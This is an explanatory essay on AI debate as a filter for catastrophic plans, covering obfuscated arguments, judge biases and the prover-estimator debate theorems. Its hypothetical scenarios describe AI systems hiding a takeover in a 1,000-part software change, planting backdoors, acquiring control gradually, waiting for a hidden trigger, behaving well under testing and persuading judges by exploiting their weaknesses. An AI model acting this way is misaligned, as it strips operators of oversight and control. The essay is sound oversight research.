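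*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* uses this view to argue for debate. It assumes that every bad proposal has a "defeater", an explanation that defeats it. A critic could also invent a false defeater for a good plan, so the argument needs a second assumption, that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own. Depending on how the first assumption is worded, the guarantee may cover only sufficiently bad options, which is all a catastrophe filter needs.

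To reward honesty, the essay proposes scoring each statement separately. A debater gains one point for an objection that the judge finds decisive and loses two when the opponent answers with a decisive objection. Conceding loses no more points. An objection is therefore worth making only if it is more than about twice as likely to convince the judge as to be convincingly refuted. After a discussion with Shah, the essay's author acknowledged that there was little argument for this scoring. If dishonest debaters can always find another convincing reply, no scoring rule will let the judge tell honest play from dishonest play.

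Even if both assumptions hold, obfuscated arguments remain possible. The assumptions guarantee that a defeater exists, but the critic still has to find it. In the factoring debate, the proposer may falsely claim that one of many long intervals contains no prime factors of RSA-2048. The factor in that interval is a perfect defeater, but the critic has no practical way to find it. Catastrophes also aren't special in requiring the critic to find only one good reason, since a single false step defeats any conjunctive argument.

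Catastrophe flagging may give the critic a second way to challenge a plan. The critic can ignore the flaw in the proposer's safety argument and argue directly that the plan is dangerous, for example by showing that a software change sends an administrator's password to an outside address. Barnes had a similar direct argument in the debate about the two pipes, that perpetual motion is impossible. Such direct evidence works if the critic has it and the judge gives it more weight than an unrefuted argument for safety.

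### What tests can settle

Ngo's own reason is the strongest of the three. Ngo expects empirical evidence to be a big advantage, because people who worry about harmful actions are worried about arguments with verifiable consequences. The 2020 physics debates did not allow for empirical evidence, which was one of Ngo's doubts about them.

A test can show that a conclusion is false without revealing the flaw in the argument for it. Suppose an AI rewrites a hospital's backup system and defends the new version with an argument of 1,000 steps. The critic cannot say which step is false but predicts that the system will fail to restore patient records after a power cut. The judge can test this prediction without searching the argument, by copying the system into a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage), cutting the power and checking whether the records are restored.

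The gain over spot checks is large. Suppose that the judge gives the system a 50% chance of being sound, and that the test would expose a faulty system nine times out of ten and always pass a sound one. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

One test raised the judge's confidence from 50% to about 91%, compared with about 50.5% after the twenty spot checks in the earlier example.

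All of this depends on the 90% figure. The test has to be cheap and safe enough to run, and similar enough to the real situation to trigger the failure. Tests for catastrophes often fail to meet one of these conditions.

Some plans are irreversible. Researchers can't release an engineered microbe into the ocean to find out whether it will spread, but they can test, for example, how fast it grows in a tank or whether a built-in off switch works. Someone still has to argue that the tank is enough like the ocean, and that argument may be long and fragile. Obfuscation can then occur in that argument instead, although there may be much less room for it.

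Some catastrophes are delayed. A plan that hands an AI a little more control over a company's accounts each month may look excellent for years, and a three-month trial would show only that the first three months go well. Simulations can cover a longer period, but then the debaters have to argue about the simulation's assumptions.

Conditional catastrophes, which happen only in response to a signal, are the hardest to test for. ARC describes an AI that might wait for someone to solve a particular cryptographic puzzle. If the signal were the factors of RSA-2048, testers could not supply it, and the AI would pass every trial. An AI may also behave well because it suspects that it is being tested. If a test has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a harmful AI's bad behaviour, a judge who thought the AI was 50% likely to be harmful should barely change that estimate when it passes.

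Debaters can sometimes get around these limits by showing the judge the present cause of a future harm. A backdoor would do its harm later, but the judge can already inspect the code that creates it in the pull request, along with any new account or change of permissions. Ngo's argument is therefore most convincing when the dangerous mechanism is already visible in the plan and the critic knows where to look, and least convincing when the danger comes from how people, markets or other AIs will react over several years.

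### Yudkowsky's objection

In the comments, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superhuman AI, attacked Ngo's account of reasoning. He supposed that arguments come in increasing levels of sophistication, and that one person is born able to appreciate the next level. This ability would not help that person win arguments, because nobody else would find the more sophisticated arguments convincing yet. He concluded that the ability to recognise better arguments must have been useful for something other than persuasion. If arguments served only to persuade, he added, there would be no reason for persuasive arguments to also help people build a spaceship.

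Ngo's post now includes a clarification that partly answers this objection. In Sperber and Mercier's account, people also use reason to evaluate the arguments others address to them, which includes trying to find out which arguments are right. This makes the theory more plausible, but it also makes the success of human reasoning less surprising, and therefore weaker evidence that debate would still work under bad incentives.

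Yudkowsky's larger objection is to relying on a human judge. Suppose an AI writes sentences, a human rates each from 1 to 100, and training makes the AI seek high ratings. Human brains evolved to resist persuasion by other humans, but an AI that searches much harder for persuasive sentences than humans do will find some that score well because they exploit weaknesses in human judgement.

A small model shows the effect. Let *V* be the true quality of a sentence, *D* the error in the rating, and *U* = *V* + *D* the rating itself. Assume that *V* and *D* are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero. The expected quality of a sentence with rating *u* is then

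*u* × var(*V*) / (var(*V*) + var(*D*))

where var means variance, a measure of spread. If both variances are 1, a sentence with a rating of 3 has an expected quality of 1.5, and the other half of its rating is error. If the variance of the error is 10, a sentence with a rating of 11 has an expected quality of only 1. In this model a higher rating still means a better sentence on average. Yudkowsky's worry is that real ratings are much less reliable in some regions than in others, and that a hard search will end up in the least reliable ones.

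For a catastrophe filter, *U* is how safe a plan looks and *V* is how safe it is. An AI that searches a great many plans and arguments for the most convincing combination may therefore select plans that look safer than they are.

The usual defence of debate is that an equally capable critic helps the judge with this search, because the critic gains by exposing the trick. But the critic's warning is itself an argument, which the same judge has to evaluate. Another commenter on Ngo's post compared debate with Go, where the rules are fixed and each move is small, so no stone can rearrange the board. An argument may be able to do something like that if people have exploitable weaknesses. The commenter thought debate was more promising for objective questions than for moral ones, but still thought a debater might win with a strategy that people would regard as cheating. Ngo replied by aiming at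 a more forgiving question, hoping to use debate to assess candidate training methods and research directions. Ngo expected that many techniques would produce safe AI and thought debate might make them easier to find. Missing some good techniques would then matter little, although approving a bad one could still be disastrous.

A participant in the later discussion with Shah doubted that flawed rewards would lead to catastrophe without warning, because earlier, weaker AIs would exploit the same flaws and produce bad but survivable results that developers would notice. Shah agreed that this problem would probably not come as a surprise but remained somewhat worried about it. The participant's argument assumes that developers would then repair the underlying weakness, not just block the particular exploit they noticed.

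Yudkowsky describes a different failure from obfuscation, in which the critic may know exactly what is wrong and explain it, but the judge sides with the proposer anyway. With an obfuscated argument, the judge would accept the correction, but the critic cannot find the flaw. One can tell the cases apart by asking whether the critic would win if told where the flaw is. If so, the argument was obfuscated, and if not, the judge was misled.

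Present-day human judges can be misled. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had language models debate who was guilty in detective stories with known solutions. They rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for example by adding professional jargon or logical fallacies, or by making the speeches longer. Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the changes moved verdicts toward the side with the rewritten speeches by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). That side was sometimes the true culprit's and sometimes an innocent suspect's.

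Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a random rhetorical flourish would probably have less effect. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. In a live debate, a critic might reduce the effect by doing so, but an AI trained to win might find stronger tricks.

Several judges may be harder to mislead than one. Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting among human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any group method they tried with people. However, adding judges does not help a critic who cannot find the flaw.

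## The view that dangerous plans can be obfuscated just as easily

A critic who cannot find the flaw in an argument has the same problem whether the debate is about floating ice or a plan that might be catastrophic. A proposer can apply the 2020 recipe to "This plan is safe" as to any other claim. If this works, limiting debate to catastrophes does not solve the problem, and in one respect makes it worse.

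Barnes and Christiano took their examples from physics, formal logic and prime numbers, not from plans, so the extension to plans is an inference from their construction. Later descriptions of the problem, such as the one in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), are equally general. They do not exclude claims about safety, but they give no reason to think that real plans contain the kind of subclaims the recipe needs.

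### Why the 2020 team cared about plans

Ngo thought the 2020 team asked too much of debate by trying to use it to draw out everything a model knows. The team wanted this in order to catch dangerous plans. In an appendix to their post, Barnes and Christiano write that if a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, it should also tell people what those consequences are.

They were thinking of harm from misalignment, where an AI pursues aims its developers do not share, rather than harm from incompetence. A misaligned model knows what its dangerous action will do and that people would object. A supervisor who knew everything the model knew would also foresee the harm, and could train the model not to propose such plans.

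On a podcast, Barnes informally described to Filan how a debate about a plan might go. One copy of the model suggests a plan and says that it has good consequences. Another copy replies that the first chose the plan because it would give the model a lot of power. If the critic can substantiate this, people reject the plan and train against it. If the critic cannot, and the plan otherwise looks good, they accept it. This arrangement is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments because a plan that looks good passes unless the critic can show a flaw.

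Barnes also thought that knowing everything the model knows would be enough for safety, but was less sure that it was necessary. This leaves room for Ngo's view, since debate could fall short of that aim and still catch catastrophic plans. But because Barnes connected the aim to safety, the 2020 result cannot be dismissed as a failure at a more academic task.

### Why safety is a fragile claim

A plan is safe only if no part of it leads to disaster, either alone or together with other parts. This claim is conjunctive, so one bad part makes it false. Many other claims about plans can be true even if some parts fail. A reorganisation, for example, may still save money if a tenth of its measures fail. Overseers who switch from asking whether a plan is good to asking whether it is safe may therefore make their conclusion more vulnerable to a single error.

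*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) illustrates the honest side's disadvantage with a simple model in which debaters settle a question by revealing features of the world to a judge. If the question is whether all *K* features are present, and they are, the honest debater has to reveal all *K*, while the opponent only has to avoid helping. When the claim is that every part of a plan is safe and the plan is in fact dangerous, the critic has the advantage instead, because revealing the one bad part is enough, but the critic has to know which part that is.

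Narrowing the question can also make the relevant flaw rarer. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, imagine a code change that puts all the logic for some task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer would struggle to locate them, and whoever wrote it probably would too. Suppose that a change like this has 1,000 parts, that 100 of them contain ordinary bugs, and that one other part is catastrophic. Checking 20 parts at random would probably reveal an ordinary bug, which is enough to refute the claim that the code is correct, but would almost certainly miss the catastrophic part.

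A debate about correctness would therefore probably have stopped the change, but only by luck, and only until the proposer fixed the bug and resubmitted the change. A catastrophe filter is designed to let ordinary bugs through, so it would not provide even this accidental protection.

### A software change in 1,000 parts

Suppose an AI agent helps run a company's computer systems and proposes to rewrite much of the software. The change has 1,000 parts. Part 613 would take control of the systems away from their operators, and the other 999 are useful. If someone pointed to part 613 and explained its effect, the judge would see the problem at once.

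For the safety argument to count as obfuscated, the proposer must not know where the danger is either. This could happen if nobody designed the danger. Suppose the agent tried many versions of the software in simulation and kept the ones that performed best. Versions that the operators could not interrupt did slightly better, so the search ended with one of those. Both debaters have learned from the trials that changes like this one leave the operators without control, but they have no record of which part is responsible. They are in a similar position to the honest debater in the factoring example.

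The debate could then go as follows, assuming for simplicity that part 613 does its damage alone:

1. The proposer claims that the change is safe because parts 1 to 500 leave the operators in control and parts 501 to 1,000 do too.
2. The critic knows that one of these subclaims is false. It has no idea which, and challenges the first.
3. The proposer splits parts 1 to 500 in half, the critic guesses again, and they continue until a single part remains, which happens to be part 208.
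4. The judge reads part 208 and finds nothing wrong with it.

The critic can only reply that the plan has a flaw it cannot locate. The proposer can answer that if there were a dangerous part, the critic would have named it. Barnes gave Filan an example of the same reply, in which a debater denies that RSA-2048 has factors because the opponent cannot produce any. If a plan passes unless the critic shows a flaw, the judge approves this one, and the operators lose control.

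The critic had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking part 613 by guessing, so the approval is almost no evidence that the change isn't catastrophic. A judge who gave the change a 10% chance of being catastrophic before the debate should lower that only to 9.99% afterwards.

The proposer's argument does not look suspicious, either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same kind of halving as the natural way to break down the claim that a long computation is correct, and an honest proposer with a safe plan might argue this way too. Developers who train the debaters on verdicts like these reward the proposer for this kind of argument almost every time.

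The 2020 rules did let the critic state its doubt precisely. If it gave each of the 1,000 parts a separate 0.1% chance of being dangerous, a judge who treated the parts as independent would put the chance that at least one is dangerous at 63%, although the critic is certain that one is. To avoid this, Barnes and Christiano had debaters answer each question as if the proposer's earlier answers were right. The critic then gives part 1 a 1 in 1,000 chance of being dangerous, part 2 a 1 in 999 chance if part 1 is harmless, and so on. If the first 999 parts are harmless, the last is certain to be dangerous.

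A critic can coherently claim to know that a plan contains a danger somewhere. But the judge cannot confirm this by reading part 1,000 of the plan, which is harmless, and a dishonest critic could make the same claim about a safe plan.

The 2020 team also changed how it scored probabilities, so that confident mistakes were heavily penalised. Under the simpler rule, where the side with the better answer in each debate wins, a debater who claims 99.99% when the honest figure is 98% will win 98% of the time. Now suppose the proposer puts the chance that a part of the plan is harmless at 99.999%, and the critic puts it at 99.9%. With logarithmic scoring, the critic scores about 0.001 points lower than the proposer if the part is harmless, and about 4.6 points higher if it is dangerous. If the critic's estimate is accurate, it comes out ahead over many thousands of debates, so training can reward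 its honest doubt. However, the decision about this plan rests on one debate, in which the proposer will almost certainly score higher.

The debate was effectively a draw. Barnes told Filan that the team worried as much about dishonest debaters forcing draws as about them winning, because a procedure that always ends in a draw is useless. In a safety filter, a draw can also be dangerous if it counts as approval.

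### Whether real plans are uncertain enough

A reviewer who needed half an hour for each part of a 1,000-part plan could read them all in 500 hours, which is little time to spend on avoiding a catastrophe, and a group of AI reviewers could finish much sooner. The threat is serious only if the plan has far more parts, if each part needs a long argument of its own, or if the danger comes from a combination of parts. A plan with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs, and at half an hour per pair, one person would need about 125 working years to check them.

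The recipe also needs subclaims that are relevant, plausible and about equally uncertain, and Barnes has come to doubt that a proposer can always find them. Part of this is easier with plans. The proposer does not have to invent hundreds of statements about the world, because the plan already has a list of parts, and "these parts are harmless" is a relevant and plausible claim.

Even creating uncertainty is harder when the debate is only about whether a plan is dangerous. In a real software change, most parts have nothing to do with who controls the system. If the critic can rule out 950 of 1,000 parts, it can check the remaining 50 in 25 hours. In a debate about whether the software is entirely correct, all 1,000 would still be suspect. The narrower question can therefore make the flaw much easier to find, which is a better reason for optimism than the size of catastrophes.

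How much it helps depends on whether the 950 parts are in fact harmless. They were judged harmless because of what such parts usually do, but a part may have an unusual effect in this system. Training could make this problem worse. If critics reliably catch dangers in the obvious places, the dangerous plans that still win will be those with dangers elsewhere, and a proposer that learns from its wins will produce more of them.

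The proposer also chooses how to divide the argument. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes distinguishes debates that follow the structure of the debaters' own understanding from debates that do not. In the first kind, the debaters could easily tell which branch contains a flaw. Suppose the critic understands the software by function, such as billing, storage and access. If the proposer divides the change the same way, the critic can go straight to access. The critic's understanding helps much less if the proposer divides the change by the order in which the files appear, or argues that the change is safe in its first month and safe afterwards. Judges could insist on a division by function, but they would need to know enough about the software to recognise one.

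### Dangers that nobody put there

The 2020 alignment rationale does not quite match the definition of an obfuscated argument. Barnes and Christiano were worried about a model that knows what its dangerous plan will do, but in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the flaw is. An AI that had put part 613 into the change on purpose would know where the flaw was, and a critic with the same knowledge could name it. A critic without that knowledge would lose because the proposer had kept a secret, which is a different problem and calls for different remedies.

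Obfuscation is therefore mainly a threat when an AI knows, or strongly suspects, how a plan will turn out but does not know why. The software example creates this situation by assuming a blind search through many versions. That assumption is plausible because reinforcement learning rewards results, so a system can learn which plans get good results without learning why they work. But nobody has measured how often dangerous plans would be like this, and the physics debates cannot be used to estimate it.

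Even then, the critic can argue directly that changes like this one have ended with the operators losing control. Whether it can persuade the judge depends on how it came to know this. In the software example, it learned this from simulations. If the judge can rerun some of them and see the operators lose control, the critic wins without finding part 613. Ngo relies on this kind of verifiable consequence.

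The critic is worse off if its knowledge is a general impression left by long training. In the same discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's protocol, Barnes considers the hope that, for anything the debaters know, the honest side can usually find a compact argument that small errors would not ruin. Barnes thinks counterexamples are easy to find and cites Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate between languages without seeing translated examples. Such a model may know what a sentence means but have no argument for it that a person could check. Barnes adds that cases like this may be relatively rare. For plans, the corresponding case is an AI that can tell that a proposal will end badly in the way an experienced reader can tell that a translation is wrong.

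### When the danger is visible in one step

The recipe for obfuscation does little to help the proposer if the critic has looked at a part of the plan that is recognisably dangerous by itself. Many ways of taking control from people may involve such a part, and a small change has few places to hide one.

A danger can also build up across many parts of a plan. Suppose ten of the 1,000 parts each remove a little of what the operators can see. Any one of these losses would be acceptable, but together they would keep the operators from noticing that anything is wrong. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten parts out of 1,000, so the critic cannot examine every group.

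A critic can show that a plan is dangerous even if each step does too little harm to matter on its own. Financial auditors deal with a similar problem by adding up errors that are each too small to matter but are serious in total. The critic can likewise compare everything the operators could see and stop before the plan is carried out with what they could see and stop afterward. This works as long as the harm accumulates in something that people have thought to measure.

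Some combinations do not add up in this way. Two parts may be harmless separately, remove nothing that anyone is measuring, and cause a disaster only when they interact under particular conditions. The critic can suggest that parts 40 and 702 might interact badly, and the proposer can reply that part 511 would probably prevent it. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* describes how a dishonest debater can stall with exchanges like this, which pair an unlikely problem with an equally unlikely fix, until the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. These plans are the closest to the factoring example. A critic that has ruled out 100,000 pairs still has no evidence of danger to show the judge, and may be no better at guessing which of the other 399,500 is dangerous.

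## The view that plans not shown to be safe should be refused

The critic was certain that the 1,000-part software change contained a danger but could not say where, so the judge approved it. The judge did so under a default rule that a plan goes ahead unless the critic shows a flaw. Overseers could instead refuse every plan that the proposer has not shown to be safe. The critic's failure to find the danger in part 613 would then not be enough to get the change approved.

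| Default rule | Dangerous plan, obfuscated argument | Safe plan, equally fragile argument |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve unless the critic shows a flaw** | Approved (missed catastrophe) | Approved |
| **Refuse unless the proposer shows that the plan is safe** | Refused | Refused (false alarm) |

Because of obfuscation, the judge cannot tell the safe plan from the dangerous one, so it has to treat them alike, and the default determines which one it gets wrong. Refusing by default turns a failure of soundness, where the judge approves a dangerous plan, into a failure of completeness, where it rejects a useful one.

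This remedy suits catastrophe flagging better than it suits the ambitious use of debate. The ambitious use is meant to answer questions such as which of two drugs works better, and a judge who rejects every fragile argument is left without an answer. With a safety filter, the overseers can decline to carry out the plan, which is usually safe. But if the plan is an emergency repair to a failing dam, refusing it may lead to catastrophe, so doing nothing needs a safety argument as much as the repair does.

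The cautious default also needs a standard of proof. If overseers count a plan as safe whenever the proposer wins an ordinary recursive debate, the obfuscated argument for the software change still wins. Accepting only arguments that a person can read from start to finish would protect overseers from obfuscation but leave them little use for debate. Researchers have looked for a standard between these extremes.

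### Writing out the whole argument

Robert Moses, who held no elected office, gained enormous power over building in New York by drafting laws with a few key phrases that legislators did not understand. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the case to show why it would help to involve an equally skilled opponent in the drafting. If the draft came with a written account of what every phrase does and why, the opponent could use it to find the phrase that gives Moses control and show the legislators only that phrase.

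Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2023, works like this:

1. The proposer writes out the entire argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.
2. The critic points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, and the result decides the debate.

The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what a person would say about each step, rather than asking one. For an argument of *T* steps, an honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and it can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the judge has to answer does not grow with *T*.

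In this scheme, the critic can check every step that the proposer can write, so the proposer cannot hide a flaw. To claim that a range of numbers contains no factor of RSA-2048, for example, the proposer would have to write out the work that rules them out, and nobody could finish writing it for a range of any useful size. It is therefore reasonable to approve a plan unless the critic finds a flaw, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest this rule for deployment. Whether plans are approved or refused by default matters when the critic cannot search the whole argument.

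The drawback is the length of the argument. In the software example, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that if an AI relies on a rule of thumb from its training, the version that people can check may even be as long as the training data.

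Recursion would reduce how much the proposer has to write. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only an AI can judge, and each takes another 1,000 steps to explain to a person. Explaining all of them would take a million steps. If the critic instead picks one of the original steps and the proposer explains only that one, the proposer writes 2,000 steps in total. But if exactly one of the original steps is wrong and neither debater knows which, the critic has to guess, so the problem of obfuscated arguments returns.

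The same post sketches a fix in which the critic may challenge the proposer with related problems, constructed so that the critic already knows the answers. In the factoring example, the critic could secretly multiply two large primes and ask which range contains a factor of the product. If the proposer cannot answer, it has shown that it cannot tell where factors lie, so the judge has no reason to trust its claims about RSA-2048. The fix works for only some problems.

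A further difficulty is that people disagree. In the version of the protocol that allows for this, the proposer states how likely a person is to accept each step. If the proposer says that 75% of people would find a serious flaw in some study and the critic objects, the judge polls people and compares the result with 75%. Small errors in these percentages can add up over a long argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number *K*, the maximum change in the final answer's probability relative to the largest change in any single percentage. The judge needs a number of opinions proportional to *K*². An argument of a million steps with *K* = 10 is manageable in principle, but *K* can be as large as the number of steps, and then polling takes more work than checking the whole argument. The constants are also impractically large, and even at *K* = 1 the protocol as printed requires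 about 20 million opinions on the disputed step.

The guarantee in this version is modest too. A true claim wins with probability at least 3/5, and a false one with probability at most 2/5. A filter that let through two in five dangerous plans would be useless, but overseers can repeat the debate and accept the majority result. About 130 independent repetitions reduce the error rate to 1%.

### An estimator in place of a critic

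Prover-estimator debate keeps the short, recursive form and changes the critic's job. The version described here is the revision that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026. The proposer is now called the prover. Its opponent, the estimator, never has to pick out the false subclaim and only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover must then find a mistake in those probabilities. For the claim that a plan is safe, the debate runs as follows:

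1. The estimator states the probability that the plan is safe. A random draw with that probability comes out "safe" or "not safe", and the prover receives a small reward if the result matches its own answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
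4. Another random draw makes each subclaim true or false according to these probabilities. An agreed rule, such as "all of them must be true", turns the results into a verdict on the current claim.
5. If the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction that the prover named, the estimator pays the prover in proportion to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, the prover pays the estimator.
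6. The prover chooses one subclaim, and the debaters return to step 2. After *d* splits, the judge checks the last subclaim directly, and the payment depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's answer.

The payments grow by a constant factor each round, so the comparison with the judge's answer counts most.

Suppose that one of a plan's ten parts is dangerous and neither AI can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 10% chance of being dangerous. The prover has to choose a part and will probably choose a harmless one, for which the right figure is 0%, so the estimator is off by 10 percentage points. The prover then splits that part into ten pieces, again so that nobody could tell which piece would be dangerous if one were. The estimator gives each piece a 1% chance and is probably off by 1 percentage point. In an ordinary debate the prover would now win outright,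 but here it receives a reward based on that 1-point error.

Even this payment disappears on average. The prover says that the estimator is too worried about the chosen piece. It is right 99 times in 100 and gains 0.01 each time. Once in 100 times the piece is the dangerous one, and the prover loses 0.99:

0.99 × 0.01 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0

If the prover claims that the estimator's probability of danger is too low, the gains and losses swap but still cancel. The prover can make a net gain only if it has information, missing from the estimator's probabilities, about where the danger is.

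The estimator can therefore usefully report that the plan contains a danger somewhere, which the critic in the software debate could not do. The judge doesn't need to confirm this, because the estimator loses nothing on average if its estimates are accurate.

### How the estimator finds good probabilities

In the ten-part example, the estimator could treat all parts alike because the prover knew nothing about them. Suppose instead the prover has noticed that dangers are more common in access-control code than in billing code. If the estimator gives every part the same probability of danger, the prover can make money by repeatedly choosing billing code and saying that the estimator's probability is too high. To stop this, the estimator has to lower its probability for billing code and raise it for access-control code.

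The proof of soundness repeats this kind of correction, starting from arbitrary probabilities. Whenever some test the prover could carry out distinguishes the probabilities from the truth by more than a small amount δ, the proof adjusts them to remove the difference. Each correction makes measurable progress, so the process must end after a number of corrections proportional to 2^*q*/δ². The estimator may still not know where the flaw is, but no test the prover could carry out now distinguishes its probabilities from the truth by more than δ.

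Nobody can run this procedure as it stands, because each correction requires the true answers, which may take exponentially long to compute. The procedure proves that a reasonably small estimator exists, but training has to find it. The estimator also has to respond to a particular prover, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times during training for every update to the prover. Guan and Hou (2026) report in *When Debate Fails* that debaters trained on this game settled into degenerate strategies, so the existence of a good estimator is weak evidence that ordinary training will produce one.

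The proof also lets the estimator use the prover's abilities as often as it needs, so the prover cannot have relevant knowledge that the estimator lacks.

### Stability

An estimator might also call every safe plan dangerous by placing a little doubt on each subclaim, since it would lose almost nothing when the judge checked one of them. Only a stable argument protects an honest prover from this.

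An argument is ρ-stable if small errors about the subclaims grow by at most a factor of ρ. More exactly, if the estimator's probability for every subclaim is within ε of the truth, the probability that the verdict on the main claim is wrong must be at most ρε. This must hold for every ε, however the errors are related to one another.

In the earlier example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it. If two thirds do, the estimator can overturn the majority by making a quarter of the supporting papers, chosen at random in each draw, come out false. Its probability for each supporting paper is then off by 1/4, but the verdict is always wrong. The error grows from 1/4 to 1, so ρ is 4. If all *n* subclaims have to be true, the estimator can make just one, chosen at random in each draw, come out false. Its probability for each subclaim is then off by only 1/*n*, but the verdict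 is again always wrong, so ρ is *n*.

The rules set the growth of the payments equal to ρ. With ρ = 4 and two splits, the opening reward is 1/64, and the payments for the first split, the second split and the judge's check are scaled by 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Suppose that the plan is safe, the prover is honest, and the estimator gives the plan a 0% chance of being safe. This lie deprives the prover of the opening reward of 1/64, but the estimator then has to pay for it in one of three ways:

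- It can be honest about the subclaims. These show that the plan is safe, which contradicts the opening 0%, and the estimator pays 1/16.
- It can lie about the subclaims to stay consistent. Because the argument is 4-stable, it must be off by at least 1/4 on one of them. The prover chooses that one, and if the estimator is honest from then on, it pays 1/4 of 1/4, which is 1/16.
- It can lie again after the second split, where it must be off by at least 1/16 on some subclaim. The judge checks that subclaim, and the estimator pays 1/16.

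Whichever it does, the estimator saves 1/64 and loses 1/16, so lying does not pay.

Suppose the payments still grow fourfold but the prover's only argument is conjunctive, with 100 subclaims at each split. The estimator says the plan has no chance of being safe and stays consistent by giving each subclaim a 1% chance of being false. After the second split, it needs only a 0.01% chance for each. When the judge finds that the chosen subclaim is true, the estimator pays 0.0001, much less than the 1/64 (about 0.016) it saved, so the prover was unable to defend a safe plan even though it told the truth.

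Overseers could prevent this by making the rewards grow a hundredfold each round, but the first reward would then be one millionth, which is a very weak training signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol rejects arguments like this one, since it cannot tell a true claim from a false one when the argument is unstable. The prover needs only one stable argument, and training should lead it to use that one because the others lose on average. The filter's usefulness therefore depends on how many safe plans have a stable argument.

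### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main result, Theorem 6.1, has two parts, completeness and soundness. Let *x* be a question (here, whether some plan is safe), *L*(*x*) the correct answer, *A*(*x*) the prover's answer, and *V*(*x*) the prover's total payoff in the debate. As before, *q* is the number of subclaims in each split, *d* is the number of splits from top to bottom, and ρ is the stability constant.

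**Completeness.** Suppose that the prover is able to answer the question and all its subclaims correctly for all but a fraction γ of the questions, and that its arguments are ρ-stable for all but a fraction γ. Then the prover has a strategy that, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions and against any estimator, earns

E[*V*(*x*)] ≥ 1 / ρ^(*d*+1)

where E means the average over the random draws in the debate.

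**Soundness.** For every strategy of the prover and every margin η above zero, there is an estimator that holds the prover to

E[*V*(*x*)] ≤ Pr[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] / ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where E now also averages over the questions, and Pr[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly. The size of the estimator, measured in elementary computing steps that may include consulting the prover, is at most proportional to

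*q* × 2^(3*q*) × *n* × *d*² / η²

where *n* is the length of the question in bits.

With ρ = 4 and *d* = 2, an honest prover with stable arguments earns at least 1/64 on average. A prover that always lies earns at most η, and one that is right nine times in ten earns at most 0.9/64 + η. Telling the truth therefore earns the most, provided that η is small compared with 1/64.

The soundness result does not assume stability. Even if a dishonest prover splits its claim in the most fragile way it can find, into subclaims that no one can answer, a suitable estimator will keep it from benefiting. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. This is the strongest support for the cautious default, because overseers would not have to know whether an argument is stable to be safe from it.

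Soundness also offers a way to check whether training has worked. If the prover's average payoff against a good estimator is *v*, then it answers at least a fraction (*v* − η) × ρ^(*d*+1) of the questions correctly. With the same numbers, an average payoff of 0.0150 and an η of 0.0003 would mean that at least 94% of its answers are right. The check is unreliable if training produces a poor estimator, because a dishonest prover can then earn a high payoff too.

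All these figures are averages over many questions, which may not be reassuring if a single wrong approval is a disaster. The payoff from one debate is weak evidence about any one plan. In the ten-part example, ρ is 10 because the argument is conjunctive, so an honest prover with a safe plan and two splits would earn about 0.001. The dishonest prover gains ten times as much in 99 debates out of 100 and loses all of those gains in the remaining one.

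The theorem also takes the judge's answers about the smallest subclaims as the standard of truth. If people consistently misjudge some kind of small step, a dangerous plan can pass the debate even when both debaters follow the rules. Refusing plans not shown to be safe protects against flaws that the debaters cannot find, but it would not stop this plan, because it has passed the debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic errors by the judge to future work.

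The factor 2^(3*q*) limits what kinds of argument the prover can make. It is 64 when each claim splits in two, about a billion when it splits into ten, and about 10⁸⁹ when it splits into 99. The rules therefore have to keep the number of subclaims per claim small, so a long argument needs many levels. If the prover halves the 1,000-part software change ten times, ρ is 2 and *d* is 10, so an honest prover with a safe change earns about 1/2,048. A dishonest one earns nothing on average, but rewards vary so much between debates that it would take thousands of them to see the difference. Checking all 1,000 parts would be simpler. The protocol saves work only when ρ is well below *q*, so that many subclaims support a claim and no small group of them can overturn it.

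### The error in the first version

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from 2025, was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, traced it to the definition of stability, and became coauthors on the corrected version. Only the completeness half relies on stability, so the faulty definition affected the claim that honest provers can win.

The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities, the estimator's probabilities for each subclaim given the outcomes of the earlier ones. It considered only estimators whose conditional probabilities were all nearly right. The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities, the estimator's probabilities for each subclaim regardless of the outcomes of the others.

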